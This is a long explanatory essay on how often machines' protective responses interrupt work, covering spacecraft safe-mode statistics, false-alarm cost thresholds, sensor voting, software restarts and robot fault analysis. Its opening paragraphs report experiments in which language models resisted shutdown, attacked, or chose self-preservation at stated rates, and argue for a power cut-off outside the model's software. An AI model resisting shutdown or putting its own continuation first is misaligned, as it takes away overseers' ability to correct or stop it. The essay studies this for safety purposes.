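### What the tests can show about machines in use

Suppose a company puts a language model in charge of the delivery robot and tells it to deliver everything today and look after its battery. The experiments give good reason to expect that the model's choice between the two will depend on the wording. One added sentence cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17%, and a clear order of priority stopped o4-mini from resisting shutdown. The company should say which goal comes first and what the robot should do when it can't meet both.

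The company can't use these experiments to predict how often its robot will abandon a parcel. The grid agents faced an invented poison, and the role-swap models gave advice without acting on it. Butter-Bench used a real robot, but its low-battery incident was a single run in which the same action served both the task and the robot's survival. The company also can't assume that a result for one model holds for the next, since the self-preservation rate in the role-swap test was 32% for GPT-5, 20% for GPT-5.1 and 61% for GPT-5.2.

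Even a perfect result on the company's own model would leave some risk. A model that resists shutdown 3% of the time has about a one in 20 chance of showing no resistance in 100 test runs. A company that shuts down 1,000 robots running that model every night could expect about 30 of them to resist each time. The agent's software can also drop the sentence that sets the priorities when it summarises the agent's memory, as it dropped the instruction to wait in the email case. A switch that cuts power to the motors without going through the model's software would work whatever the reason for the resistance.

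## How often do protective responses interrupt a mission?

Measuring how often protective responses interrupt real work requires counting the interruptions over years of operation, which experiments on a grid or in an office can't do. Engineers have done this for spacecraft in safe mode. In 2018 Travis Imken of JPL and his colleagues published an analysis of 240 safe-mode entries from 21 interplanetary spacecraft. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey describe the data and extend the analysis in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*.

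The records came from JPL, two other NASA centres and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. They begin with Galileo, which left for Jupiter in 1989, and include Cassini, Juno, Dawn and Mars Global Surveyor. For three Mars landers and one failed orbiter, the records cover only the flight to Mars. The database gives each entry's date, its recovery timeline where known, and its cause, classed as environment, hardware, software, operations or unknown.

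### The waiting times

The researchers described the gaps between entries with a Weibull distribution, a curve for waiting times that has two parameters. The chance that a wait has ended by time *t* is

1 − e^(−(*t*/*θ*)^*β*),

where *θ* is the scale and *β* is the shape. The scale is the time by which 63% of waits have ended. The shape determines how the chance of an ending changes as the wait goes on. If the shape is 1, the chance is the same every day. Below 1 it falls with time, and above 1 it rises. The average wait is *θ* × Γ(1 + 1/*β*), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

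| | Shape | Scale | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between safe-mode entries | 0.867 | 227.9 days | 245 days |
| Time to recover | 1.144 | 59.0 hours | 56 hours |

Half of the gaps are shorter than about 150 days, but a few very long ones raise the average to 245. The average recovery takes 2.3 days, so a typical craft spends 2.3/245, or about 1%, of its time in safe mode. Its availability, the share of time in which it can do its assigned work, would be about 99%.

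The real loss is probably higher, because a spacecraft also waits for people to notice that it has entered safe mode. Pujari and colleagues simulated a proposed Mars orbiter that would contact Earth every three days and need 12 hours to resume normal work after leaving safe mode. The wait for the next contact averages a day and a half, which brings the average interruption to about 4.3 days and the loss to 1.8%.

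Mission planners also have to allow for unusually bad outcomes. Pujari and colleagues simulated the six-year mission a million times, and in 99.7% of the runs the orbiter lost no more than 3.74% of its time, or 82 days. They had not yet compared the simulation with real missions, which would be difficult because nearly every mission in the database has at least one entry with an incomplete recovery record.

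### A rate that seems to fall

With a shape of 0.867, the chance of another entry within 30 days of the last is

1 − e^(−(30/227.9)^0.867) = 16%.

A constant rate with the same average would give 11.5%. After a year without an entry, the chance of one in the next 30 days falls to 10%. One possible reason is that the cause of the first entry often remains afterward, so the craft is most at risk while its operators are still looking for the problem.

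The same curve can appear even when no craft's risk changes. Suppose one craft enters safe mode every 100 days on average and another every 400, both at constant rates. Only 2.6% of the first craft's gaps last at least a year, compared with 40% of the second's. If an analyst pools equal numbers of gaps from both, nearly all the year-long gaps come from the second craft, so the risk seems to fall as the gap gets longer.

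The missions in the database do seem to differ in how often safing events occur. Pujari and colleagues give an average gap between events of 186 days for one Mars mission and 276 days for a mission with electric engines. In *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, Pujari (2018) also fitted a blend of two Weibull curves to the gaps, with scales of about 80 and 434 days. Both curves had shapes above 1, so neither showed the falling risk seen with a single curve. The blend had less than a third of the single curve's squared error, but a test that penalises extra parameters favoured the single curve by a margin too small to show which model is better.

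If entering safe mode itself makes another entry more likely, operators who have just brought their craft out of it should postpone risky work for a few weeks. If the pattern comes from combining data from different craft, their own craft's history is a better guide than the 16%.

### Missing records

Only about 180 of the 240 entries had a usable gap, and only about 120 had a usable recovery time. Pujari discarded all of Galileo's recovery times and says the remaining ones are usually overestimates, because few missions recorded the exact times. The 56-hour figure could therefore be too high, but nobody knows whether the missing recoveries were shorter or longer than the rest.

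The analysis also assumes that there are no cascading entries, in which a craft enters safe mode again before it has recovered from the previous entry. Juno's second entry during its 71st close pass of Jupiter, less than two hours after the first, would probably count as one. Leaving out cascading entries simplifies the statistics by making it reasonable to treat the gaps between entries as independent. But it also removes the shortest gaps, including those from any restart loop that kept sending a craft back into safe mode. The real chance of a second entry within 30 days is therefore probably above 16%.

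If all 60 or so unused entries were cascading ones, counting them would cut the average gap from 245 days to about 184. Pujari and colleagues did not correct for the end of each record. A craft's last quiet stretch ends because the mission or the data collection ends, so it should count as a gap of at least that length. If the 21 final stretches were about as long as ordinary gaps, this correction would raise the average to roughly 275 days. The records are therefore consistent with an average anywhere between 184 and 275 days.

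The earlier account of spacecraft destroyed by their own protective responses did not include the total number of such responses, and the database supplies part of it. Of Lewis, Mars Global Surveyor and Hitomi, only Mars Global Surveyor is among the 21 missions in the database. One loss in about 240 entries would be 0.4%, but a rate based on one loss is very uncertain. It also applies to interplanetary missions, while Lewis and Hitomi orbited the Earth.

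### A ceiling on false trips

The 240 entries include every recorded use of safe mode, justified or not. A craft that shuts down its instruments after a radiation hit has probably done the right thing, but it counts the same as one that responds to a voltage problem that doesn't exist. The cause labels don't show which responses were justified, since "software" could mean a program that crashed or a threshold that somebody set too low.

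One entry every 245 days is therefore an upper limit on the rate of false trips into safe mode. If a fifth of the entries were false trips, for example, a craft would have one about every three years and four months. The limit doesn't cover milder protective responses, such as the one that stopped Sentinel-1B's burns, and the data don't include missed faults.

False trips are likely to be among the entries with an unknown cause, because a trip with no fault behind it leaves investigators nothing to find. Pujari found that the gaps for these entries fell into two groups, many of them under 100 days and the rest ranging up to about 700. He couldn't explain the split. Some craft may have had an oversensitive trigger that kept firing until somebody adjusted it, but a real fault that nobody could find would produce the same pattern.

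### Planning for a stopped engine

Losing 1% or 2% of the time matters little to a craft that can take its pictures a week later. It matters more to one with electric engines, which push so gently that they have to run for weeks or months at a time. Safe mode stops the engine, and the craft drifts off its planned path until operators restart the engine.

*Optimizing Low-Thrust Trajectories for Multiple Missed Thrust Events* (Laipert, 2025) used the 2018 safe-mode model to plan for these stops on a 368-day flight to Mars. The second row of the table shows what would happen at a constant rate of one safe-mode entry per 245 days.

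| Stops during the flight | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | More than 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laipert's figures | 22.2% | 29.6% | 24.7% | 13.4% | 10.1% |
| Constant rate | 22.3% | 33.4% | 25.1% | 12.6% | 6.6% |

The two rows give the same chance of an uninterrupted flight, but Laipert's gives a higher chance of more than three stops because its shape parameter is below 1, which bunches entries together. In both rows, the craft is more likely to have several stops than exactly one, yet earlier planning methods accounted for only one.

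Laipert's program puts a four-day engine stop at one point on the route, works out the best path from there to Mars, and repeats this for stops every 20 days along the way. It then adds a second stop to each new path, and then a third. The craft's main reserve is a planned coast with the engine off just before arrival, which operators can shorten to make up for lost thrust. A longer coast lets them make up for more lost thrust but reduces the mass the craft can deliver.

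Laipert tried coasts of 40 to 50 days to find which delivered the most mass in the worst tenth of outcomes. The best coast was 40 days when the program allowed for one stop and 45 days when it allowed for up to three. Since 40 days was the shortest coast he tried, a shorter one might have been best for a single stop. The differences in delivered mass were small, so the example mainly shows that the best coast length changes with the number of stops allowed for.

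Assuming that every stop lasts four days probably understates the bad cases. According to the recovery curve, 17% of recoveries take longer than four days, not counting the time before people notice the stop. Pujari and colleagues also found that a mixture of two curves fit the recovery times better than a single curve, with about 5% of recoveries clustered around nine days.

A protective stop can also delay a mission for much longer than the stop itself lasts. Laipert cites the Dawn probe, which lost four days of thrust as it approached the dwarf planet Ceres and reached its first science orbit there 26 days late. Dawn was approaching slowly, so it had time to try again. A faster craft might have missed its target.

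Pujari and colleagues built a second model that takes the craft's class, destination and engine type into account. For the Mars orbiter's bad case, it predicted 11 entries, compared with 19 from the Weibull model. But their mission list describes Deep Space 1 as having no electric engine and Deep Impact as having one, although their introduction correctly counts Deep Space 1 among the electric missions. If the model learned from the list as printed, its forecasts for electric craft are unreliable.

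### When software fails without stopping

A watchdog timer can interrupt a machine only if the software stops resetting the timer. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop examined how often software stops producing output when it fails. Prokop and two NASA teams collected 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, mostly in spacecraft, rockets and aircraft. For each incident, they judged whether the software had produced wrong output or none, and whether a restart would have cleared the problem.

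| | Incidents | Restart would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 47 (85%) | 1 |
| No output, or a long delay | 8 (15%) | 3 |
| Total | 55 | 4 (7%) |

Hitomi and Mars Global Surveyor are in the first group. Spirit is in the second, and the teams judged that a restart would not have helped it, which fits the fact that it was stuck in a restart loop. A restart would have cleared four incidents, none of which involved a spacecraft in flight: a postponed launch of the first space shuttle, the 2003 power cut in North America, Facebook's worldwide outage in 2021, and the failure of a Patriot missile battery whose rounding error grew the longer it ran. In another case, restarts shut down the engine of the Beresheet lander during its descent to the Moon in 2019, and the lander was lost.

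The survey can't show how often restarts succeed, because successful restarts rarely become incidents, just as successful safe modes rarely lead to investigations. The same selection probably inflates the 85%, because silence is easier to detect than a wrong number, so designers catch more silent failures before they do harm.

The classifications are also partly a matter of opinion, as Prokop acknowledges. An earlier edition, *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023), covered 47 incidents and put the share with wrong output at 87%, so that figure is stable. But the share Prokop blamed on missing code rose from 30% to 40% with only eight more incidents. Unless all eight were cases of missing code, Prokop must have reclassified some earlier ones. The judgement about restarts is just as subjective.

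### An underwater vehicle's dive reports

Routine reports avoid some of this selection, because people write them whether or not anything went wrong. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution operates Sentry, a robot submarine that surveys the deep sea by itself, usually for 12 to 24 hours at a time. Its operators write a short account of every dive. Thierauf and Scheutz analysed 445 of these accounts, covering about 5,400 hours, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*.

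| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No problems | 253 | 56.9% |
| Something went wrong, but Sentry completed the mission | 168 | 37.8% |
| Mission aborted | 24 | 5.4% |

The reports include successful restarts that Prokop's list leaves out because it is a collection of disasters. In some dives, for example, a program crashed only intermittently, and the software restarted it automatically. Thierauf and Scheutz don't count these cases, so the restart success rate is unknown for Sentry too.

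Sentry's dives departed from the plan in some way 43% of the time. That includes bad weather and running out of time for reasons unrelated to the robot, so the share with a fault in Sentry itself must be lower. But an operator may not bother to mention a protective response that delayed the dive by only a minute.

The method also adds some uncertainty. Two language models sorted the problems described in the accounts, and their results fully matched for only 264 of 387 classifications. Thierauf and Scheutz settled the other 123 by hand. They report that hardware, software, the environment and people each caused a substantial share of the problems and that none caused a majority, but they don't give the shares.

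Sentry aborted a mission about once every 225 hours, while the spacecraft entered safe mode about once every 5,900 hours. A ship's crew loses part of a day when a dive ends early, so they can end dives for smaller problems. The deep sea also puts heavy mechanical stress on the vehicle. For these reasons, the difference in rates doesn't mean the submarine is 26 times less reliable.

As with the spacecraft, nobody has reported how many of the interruptions were unnecessary. The 24 aborts mean that at most 5.4% of dives ended in an unnecessary abort. Some of the aborts were certainly justified, since navigation sensors had failed and nobody on the surface could correct the robot's position. Unlike a probe at Jupiter, Sentry returns to its ship, so engineers can inspect it after an abort and find out whether the fault was real.

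## How are false alarms and maintenance costs weighed against missed faults?

An unnecessary abort costs Sentry's crew part of a day, but carrying on with a real fault could cost them the vehicle. Engineers can compare the two risks with a short calculation. Let *C* be the cost of a false trip, *L* the loss from a missed fault, and *p* the probability that the fault is real. Responding wastes *C* if there is no fault, so it costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average. Not responding costs *pL* on average. Responding is therefore cheaper when

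*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives this threshold for any yes-or-no classification in which the two kinds of mistake carry different penalties. The delivery robot that worked from a score was already using it. The robot gained 10 points for a parcel and lost 500 for a flat battery, so its threshold was 10/510, or about 2%.

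A machine that follows this rule will often respond to faults that probably aren't there. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives an example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

### What a false trip costs

*C* is how much worse it is to respond than not to respond when there is no fault, and *L* is how much worse it is to ignore a real fault than to respond to it. Some papers define them differently. In Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf*, villagers lose *C* every time they run out to the sheep, whether or not there is a wolf, and *L* is the full loss if they stay at home and the wolf comes. Under these definitions, they should run out when *p* is above *C*/*L*.

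The two versions give the same threshold if the numbers match the definitions. The delivery robot loses a 10-point parcel whenever it turns back and 510 points, including the parcel, if it runs flat, so *C*/*L* is again 10/510. Mixing the definitions can make the threshold badly wrong when a response is expensive. If every response costs 400 and the full loss is 500, the right threshold is 80%, but putting 400 and 500 into *C*/(*C* + *L*) gives 44%.

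A critical event raises *C*, the loss from a false trip. Suppose losing a spacecraft is a loss of 1,000 units, and a false trip in ordinary cruise loses 1 unit of observations. The threshold is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the craft should go into safe mode on slight evidence of a fault. During orbit insertion, a false trip could lose the mission, so *C* rises to 1,000 and the threshold to 50%.

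*L* can also fall during a critical event. If going into safe mode would lose the mission even when the fault is real, responding saves nothing, so *L* is zero and the threshold is 100%. In Elkan's analysis, the best policy is never to act if acting on a real problem loses at least as much as ignoring it. A response that restarts the computer and resumes the burn within a minute has a much lower *C* and a higher *L*, so it can be worth using on weaker evidence.

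Part of *C* is easy to overlook because it appears later, when people stop trusting the alarm. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, warns that operators who see too many false trips may bypass a safety system, sometimes permanently. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (2017) reports that investigators found tape wrapped around a warning whistle in a locomotive cab. It also describes how controllers at Los Angeles International Airport turned off a radar system's audible alert after a false alarm in 2006. Two days later, a turboprop taking off narrowly missed a regional jet.

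Designers can account for the risk that false trips will lead people to switch off an alarm. Suppose one false trip in 50 leads somebody to switch off the delivery robot's battery alarm, and the robot loses 1,000 points on average before anyone switches the alarm back on. That adds 20 points to the average loss from each false trip, which raises *C* from 10 to 30 and the threshold from 2% to nearly 6%.

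### How many alarms are real

The threshold applies to the probability that a fault is present after an alarm, which can be far lower than the monitor's accuracy suggests. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 10,000 checks. The monitor raises an alarm in 99% of the checks with a fault and in 0.1% of those without one. A million checks would turn out roughly like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
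|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 1,099 alarms, about 9%, are real. The monitor is rarely wrong on any one check, but there are so many fault-free checks that false alarms on just 0.1% of them outnumber the real faults ten to one. A 9% chance of a real fault is high enough to justify turning the delivery robot back or putting the cruising spacecraft into safe mode, but far too low to justify interrupting orbit insertion.

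An alarm from this monitor multiplies the odds of a fault by 990 (0.99/0.001), raising them from 1:9,999 to about 1:10. On an older machine with a fault in 1 of every 1,000 checks, an alarm would make the odds almost even, so about half the alarms would be real. Elkan proved a general formula for adjusting a probability to a new base rate, which here is the share of checks with a fault. The formula assumes that nothing else has changed, which may be wrong for an older machine because worn sensors can also produce more false alarms.

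A second monitor with the same accuracy can settle most doubtful cases. If both raise an alarm, the odds of a fault rise by another factor of 990 and its probability is about 99%, which is high enough to act on even during orbit insertion. Requiring both alarms would still catch 98% of real faults. This works only if the two monitors make their mistakes independently, so a second monitor that reads the same broken sensor as the first adds almost nothing.

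### How many sensors must agree

Industrial safety systems often use several channels, each with its own sensor and electronics, and respond only when enough of them signal a fault. In a two-of-three vote, for example, at least two of the three channels must signal. A channel can fail by giving a false signal, or by silently losing its ability to signal a real fault, which engineers call a dangerous failure.

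Lundteigen and Rausand of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology teach a standard way to calculate the risks of false trips and missed faults. Their *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, lecture slides that draw on their 2008 paper, covers false trips, and their *Calculation of PFD using RBD* covers missed faults. In the formulas below, *s* is the number of false signals per channel per year, *r* is the repair time, *d* is the number of dangerous failures per channel per year, and *τ* is the time between tests. The figures are based on 0.1 false signals and 0.02 dangerous failures per channel per year, 8-hour repairs, and one test a year.

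| Channels that must signal | False trips per year | Result | Share of real faults missed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | *s* | 0.1 | *dτ*/2 | 1% |
| One of two | 2*s* | 0.2 | (*dτ*)²/3 | 0.013% |
| Two of two | 2*s*²*r* | 0.000018 | *dτ* | 2% |
| Two of three | 6*s*²*r* | 0.000055 | (*dτ*)² | 0.04% |

The three channels together give 3*s* false signals a year. Each one causes a false trip only if one of the other two channels also gives a false signal before the repair is finished. The chance of that is about 2*sr*, so there are about 3*s* × 2*sr* = 6*s*²*r* false trips a year.

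The formulas for missed faults depend on how long a dangerous failure stays hidden. The test at the end of the year finds a failure that could have begun at any time since the last test, so the failure stays hidden for half a year on average. A channel with 0.02 such failures a year is therefore out of action about 1% of the time. A one-of-two system misses a fault only if both channels have failed. The chance that both have failed grows as (*dt*)² during the year and averages (*dτ*)²/3. A two-of-three system misses a fault if any two channels have failed, and it has three possible pairs, so its average chance is three times as high.

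Compared with a single channel, a system that trips when either of two channels signals very rarely misses a fault, but it has twice as many false trips. Requiring both channels to signal nearly eliminates false trips but doubles the missed faults. Requiring two of three keeps both errors low but needs a third channel.

These results depend on someone repairing a channel within hours of a false signal. If nobody visits the machine for a month, *r* is about 730 hours, and separate false signals trip the two-of-three system once every 200 years instead of once every 18,000. Lundteigen and Rausand also assume that the channels are identical and that technicians test them all at the same time.

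According to Ye, IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, gives formulas for missed faults in common arrangements, including the four above, but none for false trips. Lundteigen and Rausand explain that the standard counts a false trip as a "safe failure" because it assumes the response leaves the equipment in a safe state. They object that a false trip can be hazardous, for example if an airbag inflates while someone is driving. The label would fit Ariane 5's guidance units even less well. A related standard for the process industry, IEC 61511, does require designers to set a maximum rate of false trips, though Ye says safety engineers often ignore this.

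### Faults that all the channels share

One false trip in 18,000 years is hard to believe, because it assumes that the channels never fail together. Engineers usually allow for common-cause failures by assuming that a fixed share of each channel's failures, called *β*, affects all the channels at once. For two of three, the number of false trips per year becomes

6[(1 − *β*)*s*]²*r* + *βs*,

and the share of real faults missed becomes

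[(1 − *β*)*dτ*]² + *βdτ*/2.

The added terms represent the common causes as one extra channel that can make the whole system fail. Setting *β* to 5% changes the results as follows.

| Channels that must signal | False trips per year, independent | False trips per year, 5% shared | Faults missed, independent | Faults missed, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% | 1% |
| One of two | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.013% | 0.062% |
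| Two of two | 0.000018 | 0.005 | 2% | 2% |
| Two of three | 0.000055 | 0.005 | 0.04% | 0.086% |

The two-of-three system now has about 90 times as many false trips. Common causes account for 99% of them and for 58% of the system's missed faults. Their share of missed faults is even higher when each channel is more reliable, because independent failures then rarely coincide. In an example by Lundteigen and Rausand with better channels and a *β* of 10%, it is about 87%. To improve such a system, a designer should therefore try to make the channels fail for different reasons, perhaps by using sensors that work on different principles, rather than add a fourth identical channel, which would help little.

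The extreme case is running identical software in every channel, as on Ariane 5, because *β* is then effectively 100% for software faults that depend on the input. The two-of-three formulas reduce to *s* and *dτ*/2, the same as for one channel.

Voting also can't filter out real events that resemble the fault. Lundteigen and Rausand give the examples of sunlight and a welding flame, either of which can set off a fire detector. Three working detectors exposed to the same sunlight will all signal, causing a false trip under any voting rule.

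Channels can also fail together through separate events that happen close in time. A solar storm raises the rate of radiation upsets in all of a spacecraft's electronics while it lasts. If the storm makes each channel a hundred times as likely to give a false signal, two overlapping false signals become 10,000 times as likely. Reistle and Hamlin (2026), in *Modeling of Radiation Effects on Spacecraft Hardware*, describe a way to calculate the chance of losing several components at once from each component's recovery time and its upset rates in normal conditions and in the worst storms. They explain that the usual spacecraft risk models give the chance of a failure within some period but not when it happens, so they can't show whether two short outages overlap.

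*β* is often the least reliable number in the calculation. IEC 61508 provides a checklist for estimating it for dangerous failures, but Lundteigen and Rausand warn that the result may not apply to false signals, which can have different causes. For example, a stuck actuator can keep a valve from closing but can't make it close by accident. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* also reports weaknesses in the existing formulas for false trips and proposes replacements.

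The best voting rule also depends on *C* and *L*. Suppose a real fault occurs once in ten years, a false trip costs 1 unit and a missed fault costs 1,000. If 5% of failures are shared between channels, the expected yearly cost is 1.1 units for a single channel, 0.26 for one-of-two voting, 2.0 for two-of-two and 0.09 for two-of-three. If a false trip also costs 1,000, as in a critical event, two-of-three is still the cheapest at 5.1, but one-of-two becomes the most expensive at 200. One-of-two is better than two-of-three only if a missed fault costs more than about 8,000 times as much as a false trip, or if the third channel is too expensive.

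### How often to restart

Regular maintenance can prevent some faults from occurring at all, but it interrupts work too. The standard calculation is called age replacement. Operators replace a part when it reaches age *T*, or when it fails if that happens earlier. Let *F*(*T*) be the chance that the part fails before age *T*, *c*₁ the cost of a planned replacement and *c*₂ the higher cost of a failure. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen, in *On optimality criteria for age replacement*, give the average cost per unit of running time as

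[*c*₁(1 − *F*(*T*)) + *c*₂*F*(*T*)] / ∫₀ᵀ (1 − *F*(*x*)) d*x*.

The numerator is the average cost of one cycle, from one replacement to the next, and the integral is the average running time in a cycle.

The same formula works for software, although programs do not physically wear out. A program that runs for a long time can gradually fill its memory or build up small errors until it slows down or crashes, which engineers call software ageing. In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) proposed stopping such a program in an orderly way and immediately restarting it in a clean state. They recommended doing this when a server is least busy.

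Suppose a program's time to crash follows a Weibull distribution with shape 2 and scale 100 hours, so its failure rate rises steadily with age. A planned restart takes 0.1 hours, and recovering from a crash takes 2 hours.

| Planned restart after | Runs that end in a crash | Downtime per operating hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.01% | 10% |
| 10 hours | 1% | 1.2% |
| 23 hours | 5% | 0.9% |
| 50 hours | 22% | 1.1% |
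| 100 hours | 63% | 1.7% |
| Never | 100% | 2.3% |

Restarting every hour prevents nearly all the crashes but causes more than four times as much downtime as never restarting. The best interval is about 23 hours. Anything from 10 to 50 hours is nearly as good, so the operators don't need precise figures and can restart the program every night.

The formula assumes that operators keep the same schedule over many cycles. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen compare it with minimising the expected cost per hour within a single cycle, which suits operators who expect to revise the schedule each time. When the failure rate rises with age, that method always schedules replacement earlier. In this example it schedules replacement at 16 hours, which would barely change the long-run downtime.

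Planned restarts never pay if the failure rate doesn't rise with age. Suppose crashes come from random events at a constant rate. A program that has run for a week is then no more likely to crash in the next hour than one that has just started, so a restart uses up time without lowering the risk. If *λ* is the crash rate, the formula becomes

*c*₂*λ* + *c*₁*λ*/(e^(*λT*) − 1).

The left-hand term is the cost of never restarting, and the other term is always positive. With the same average time between crashes as before, restarting every 23 hours would raise downtime from 2.3% to 2.6%. If the failure rate falls with age, restarts are even worse, because they return the program to its riskiest period. The curve fitted to all the spacecraft safe-mode entries had a falling rate, so it does not support restarting a spacecraft on a schedule.

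The failure rate also has to rise far enough to make up for the cost of the restarts. In the example, it must eventually go more than 5% above the long-run average of one crash per 89 hours.

These results apply when operators know only how long the program has been running. Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, describe the original 1995 model, in which a program starts out healthy, then enters a degraded state from which it can crash. They assume that operators can see when the program degrades. They show that if the crash rate in the degraded state is constant, the best policy is either to restart the program as soon as it degrades or never to restart it. Suppose a program stays healthy for 240 hours on average, then crashes after another 10. Restarting it as soon as it degrades would cause about 0.04% downtime, compared with 0.8%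 without planned restarts. But such a restart needs a trigger, which can give false alarms.

### Where the numbers come from for learned systems

A learned monitor usually produces a score, but a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of a fault. Ling and Sheng point out that methods based on the threshold formula need accurate probabilities. If the scores at least rank the cases correctly, engineers can try different cut-offs on past data and keep the one with the lowest total cost. They still need to know what each kind of mistake costs, and researchers in this field usually take those costs as given.

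Recent work on robots has begun to estimate these costs. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested two models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. They saved the complete state of the simulation at many points in 1,562 attempts at various tasks, then returned to those points and tried different responses, producing 128,340 simulated continuations. This let them compare what happened after a response with what would have happened without it, which engineers can rarely do with a real machine.

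The value of an alarm depended heavily on the available response. One model failed in 66 of 481 attempts on a harder set of tasks. By a cautious estimate, only 14 of these failures had a saved point from which simply carrying on gave at least an even chance of success. The number rose to 34 when the researchers also allowed a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, sometimes put down what it was holding, and drew back. In other conditions, the same script made recovery less likely.

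Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated when it pays to stop the robot and start again. For a monitor that detects every failure immediately, the highest affordable false-alarm rate is

[*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (saving from stopping a failure) / (cost of a false alarm),

where *p* is now the share of attempts that fail. If 14% fail and stopping one saves a fifth of what a false alarm costs, the limit is (0.14/0.86) × 0.2, or about 3.3%. This is the same balance as in *C*/(*C* + *L*). With *C* = 1 and *L* = 0.2 the threshold is 83%, and at a false-alarm rate of 3.3%, 83% of this monitor's alarms are real.

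In the main experiments, even an ideal monitor was worthwhile only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. In all 15 comparisons, the real monitors did worse than never intervening, although they passed 61 of 75 tests based on the usual measures of accuracy and timing.

These limits are low partly because every failed attempt in the simulation ended when it ran out of time, so stopping early saved only the remaining time. The cost of a reset was also an assumption. Suppose instead that one failure in 20 broke the arm, and that a broken arm cost 100 times as much as a false alarm. Stopping a failure would then save 5.2 times the cost of a false alarm on average, and the limit would rise from 3.3% to about 85%. The method can therefore help a company that knows its own costs, but the 2.0% to 3.3% range shouldn't be applied to other robots.

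Many evaluations of robot monitors leave out costs. *ReAP* (2026) reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful attempts left alone. It also reports how early the warnings come. A monitor that detects 90% of failures with 5% false alarms has a balanced accuracy of 92.5%, and one that detects 80% with 0.1% false alarms has about 90%. But with the costs in the 3.3% example, the first would be worse than no monitor and the second would save money, even if both gave their alarms immediately.

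Recent studies have found software ageing but have not measured how long a program takes to crash, which is needed in the formula for planned restarts. *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (2025) ran long workloads on four applications written by language models and found signs of ageing in all four, mainly growing memory use. *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026) extends these tests to programs in JavaScript, Python and Rust and compares them with human-written ones. Both track memory use, response time and throughput, which can show that a program is getting worse but not how long it takes to crash.

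The software that runs language models also seems to age, though perhaps too slowly to matter. *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems* (2026) reports that memory use grew by tens of kilobytes an hour in every system tested over 36 hours. The growth was statistically significant, but at 50 kilobytes an hour, a leak would take more than two years to fill a gigabyte, so it wouldn't by itself justify a nightly restart. Heavier use or a different fault could make these systems crash much sooner.

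Operators could get the missing figures from their own crash logs. Dohi and colleagues noted that the right failure curve is hard to know in advance, and developed a way to estimate the best restart time directly from recorded failures. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen tested a similar approach on simulated parts that wear out. With ten recorded failures, the approach usually gave a replacement time close to the optimum. A company that updates its model or server software every few weeks may not record even ten crashes before the failure curve changes.

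## How can these faults be found before a machine is put to work?

A new delivery robot has no crash log, so its engineers have to look for faults in designs, models and trials. The mistyped frost table is an implementation fault and the 20% rule that ignores distance is a specification fault, so together they make a fair test of the available methods.

### Listing how each part can fail

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of parts. For each part, engineers write down how it could fail, what the failure would do to the whole machine, and how anyone would notice. A few lines for the delivery robot might look like this:

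| Part | Failure | Effect | How to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery gauge | Reads too low | Robot turns back with charge to spare | Compare with the energy used since charging |
| Battery gauge | Sticks at one value | Robot never turns back and runs flat | Reading stays the same while driving |
| Charging contacts | Dirt on them | Robot docks but does not charge | Charge does not rise |
| Watchdog | Timer circuit dead | Robot with hung software stays in the road | Hang the software on purpose during servicing |

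The last line is easy to forget without a list, because a dead watchdog causes no trouble until the software hangs.

FMEA would help only partly with the frost table. Engineers who wrote "reads too low" would probably add a cross-check, but nothing in the list would lead them to the mistyped figure. FMEA would not catch the 20% rule at all, because every part is working when the robot turns round 100 metres short of the customer.

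In *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2015), Crestani, Godary-Dejean and Lapierre applied the method to a real office delivery robot, a small wheeled base with sonar, bumpers and a camera. They identified 30 faults that could affect the robot while it followed a path, and gave it a way to detect each one. The robot checked for 17 of the faults by monitoring whether its software was running on time, and for another nine by testing whether a value was plausible.

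They also graded each fault as "medium" if the robot could continue its mission in some other way by itself, or "serious" if it needed a person. They left out the probability of each fault because a new robot has no fault statistics, so their table can't show which of the 30 faults deserves the most attention.

In the recorded test mission, the researchers simulated a permanent sonar failure. The robot rated it medium on this scale because it could still drive without sonar. It drove on with no obstacle avoidance until its bumper registered a collision. If the scale had graded danger as well as the chance of finishing, the robot would probably have stopped before the collision.

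### Working back from an outcome

Engineers build a fault tree in the opposite direction. They put one unwanted outcome at the top and work down through the events that could cause it, joining events with "and" if the outcome needs all of them and with "or" if any one is enough.

Suppose the outcome is that the delivery robot runs flat in the street. Its charge has to fall to 20% while it is out, and it then has to fail to reach the charger. Say the charge falls that far on 1 outing in 10. The robot then fails to get back if its gauge reads too high, which happens 1 time in 1,000, or if something blocks the road, which happens 4 times in 1,000. The chance of a flat battery is about

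0.1 × (0.001 + 0.004) = 0.0005,

or 1 outing in 2,000.

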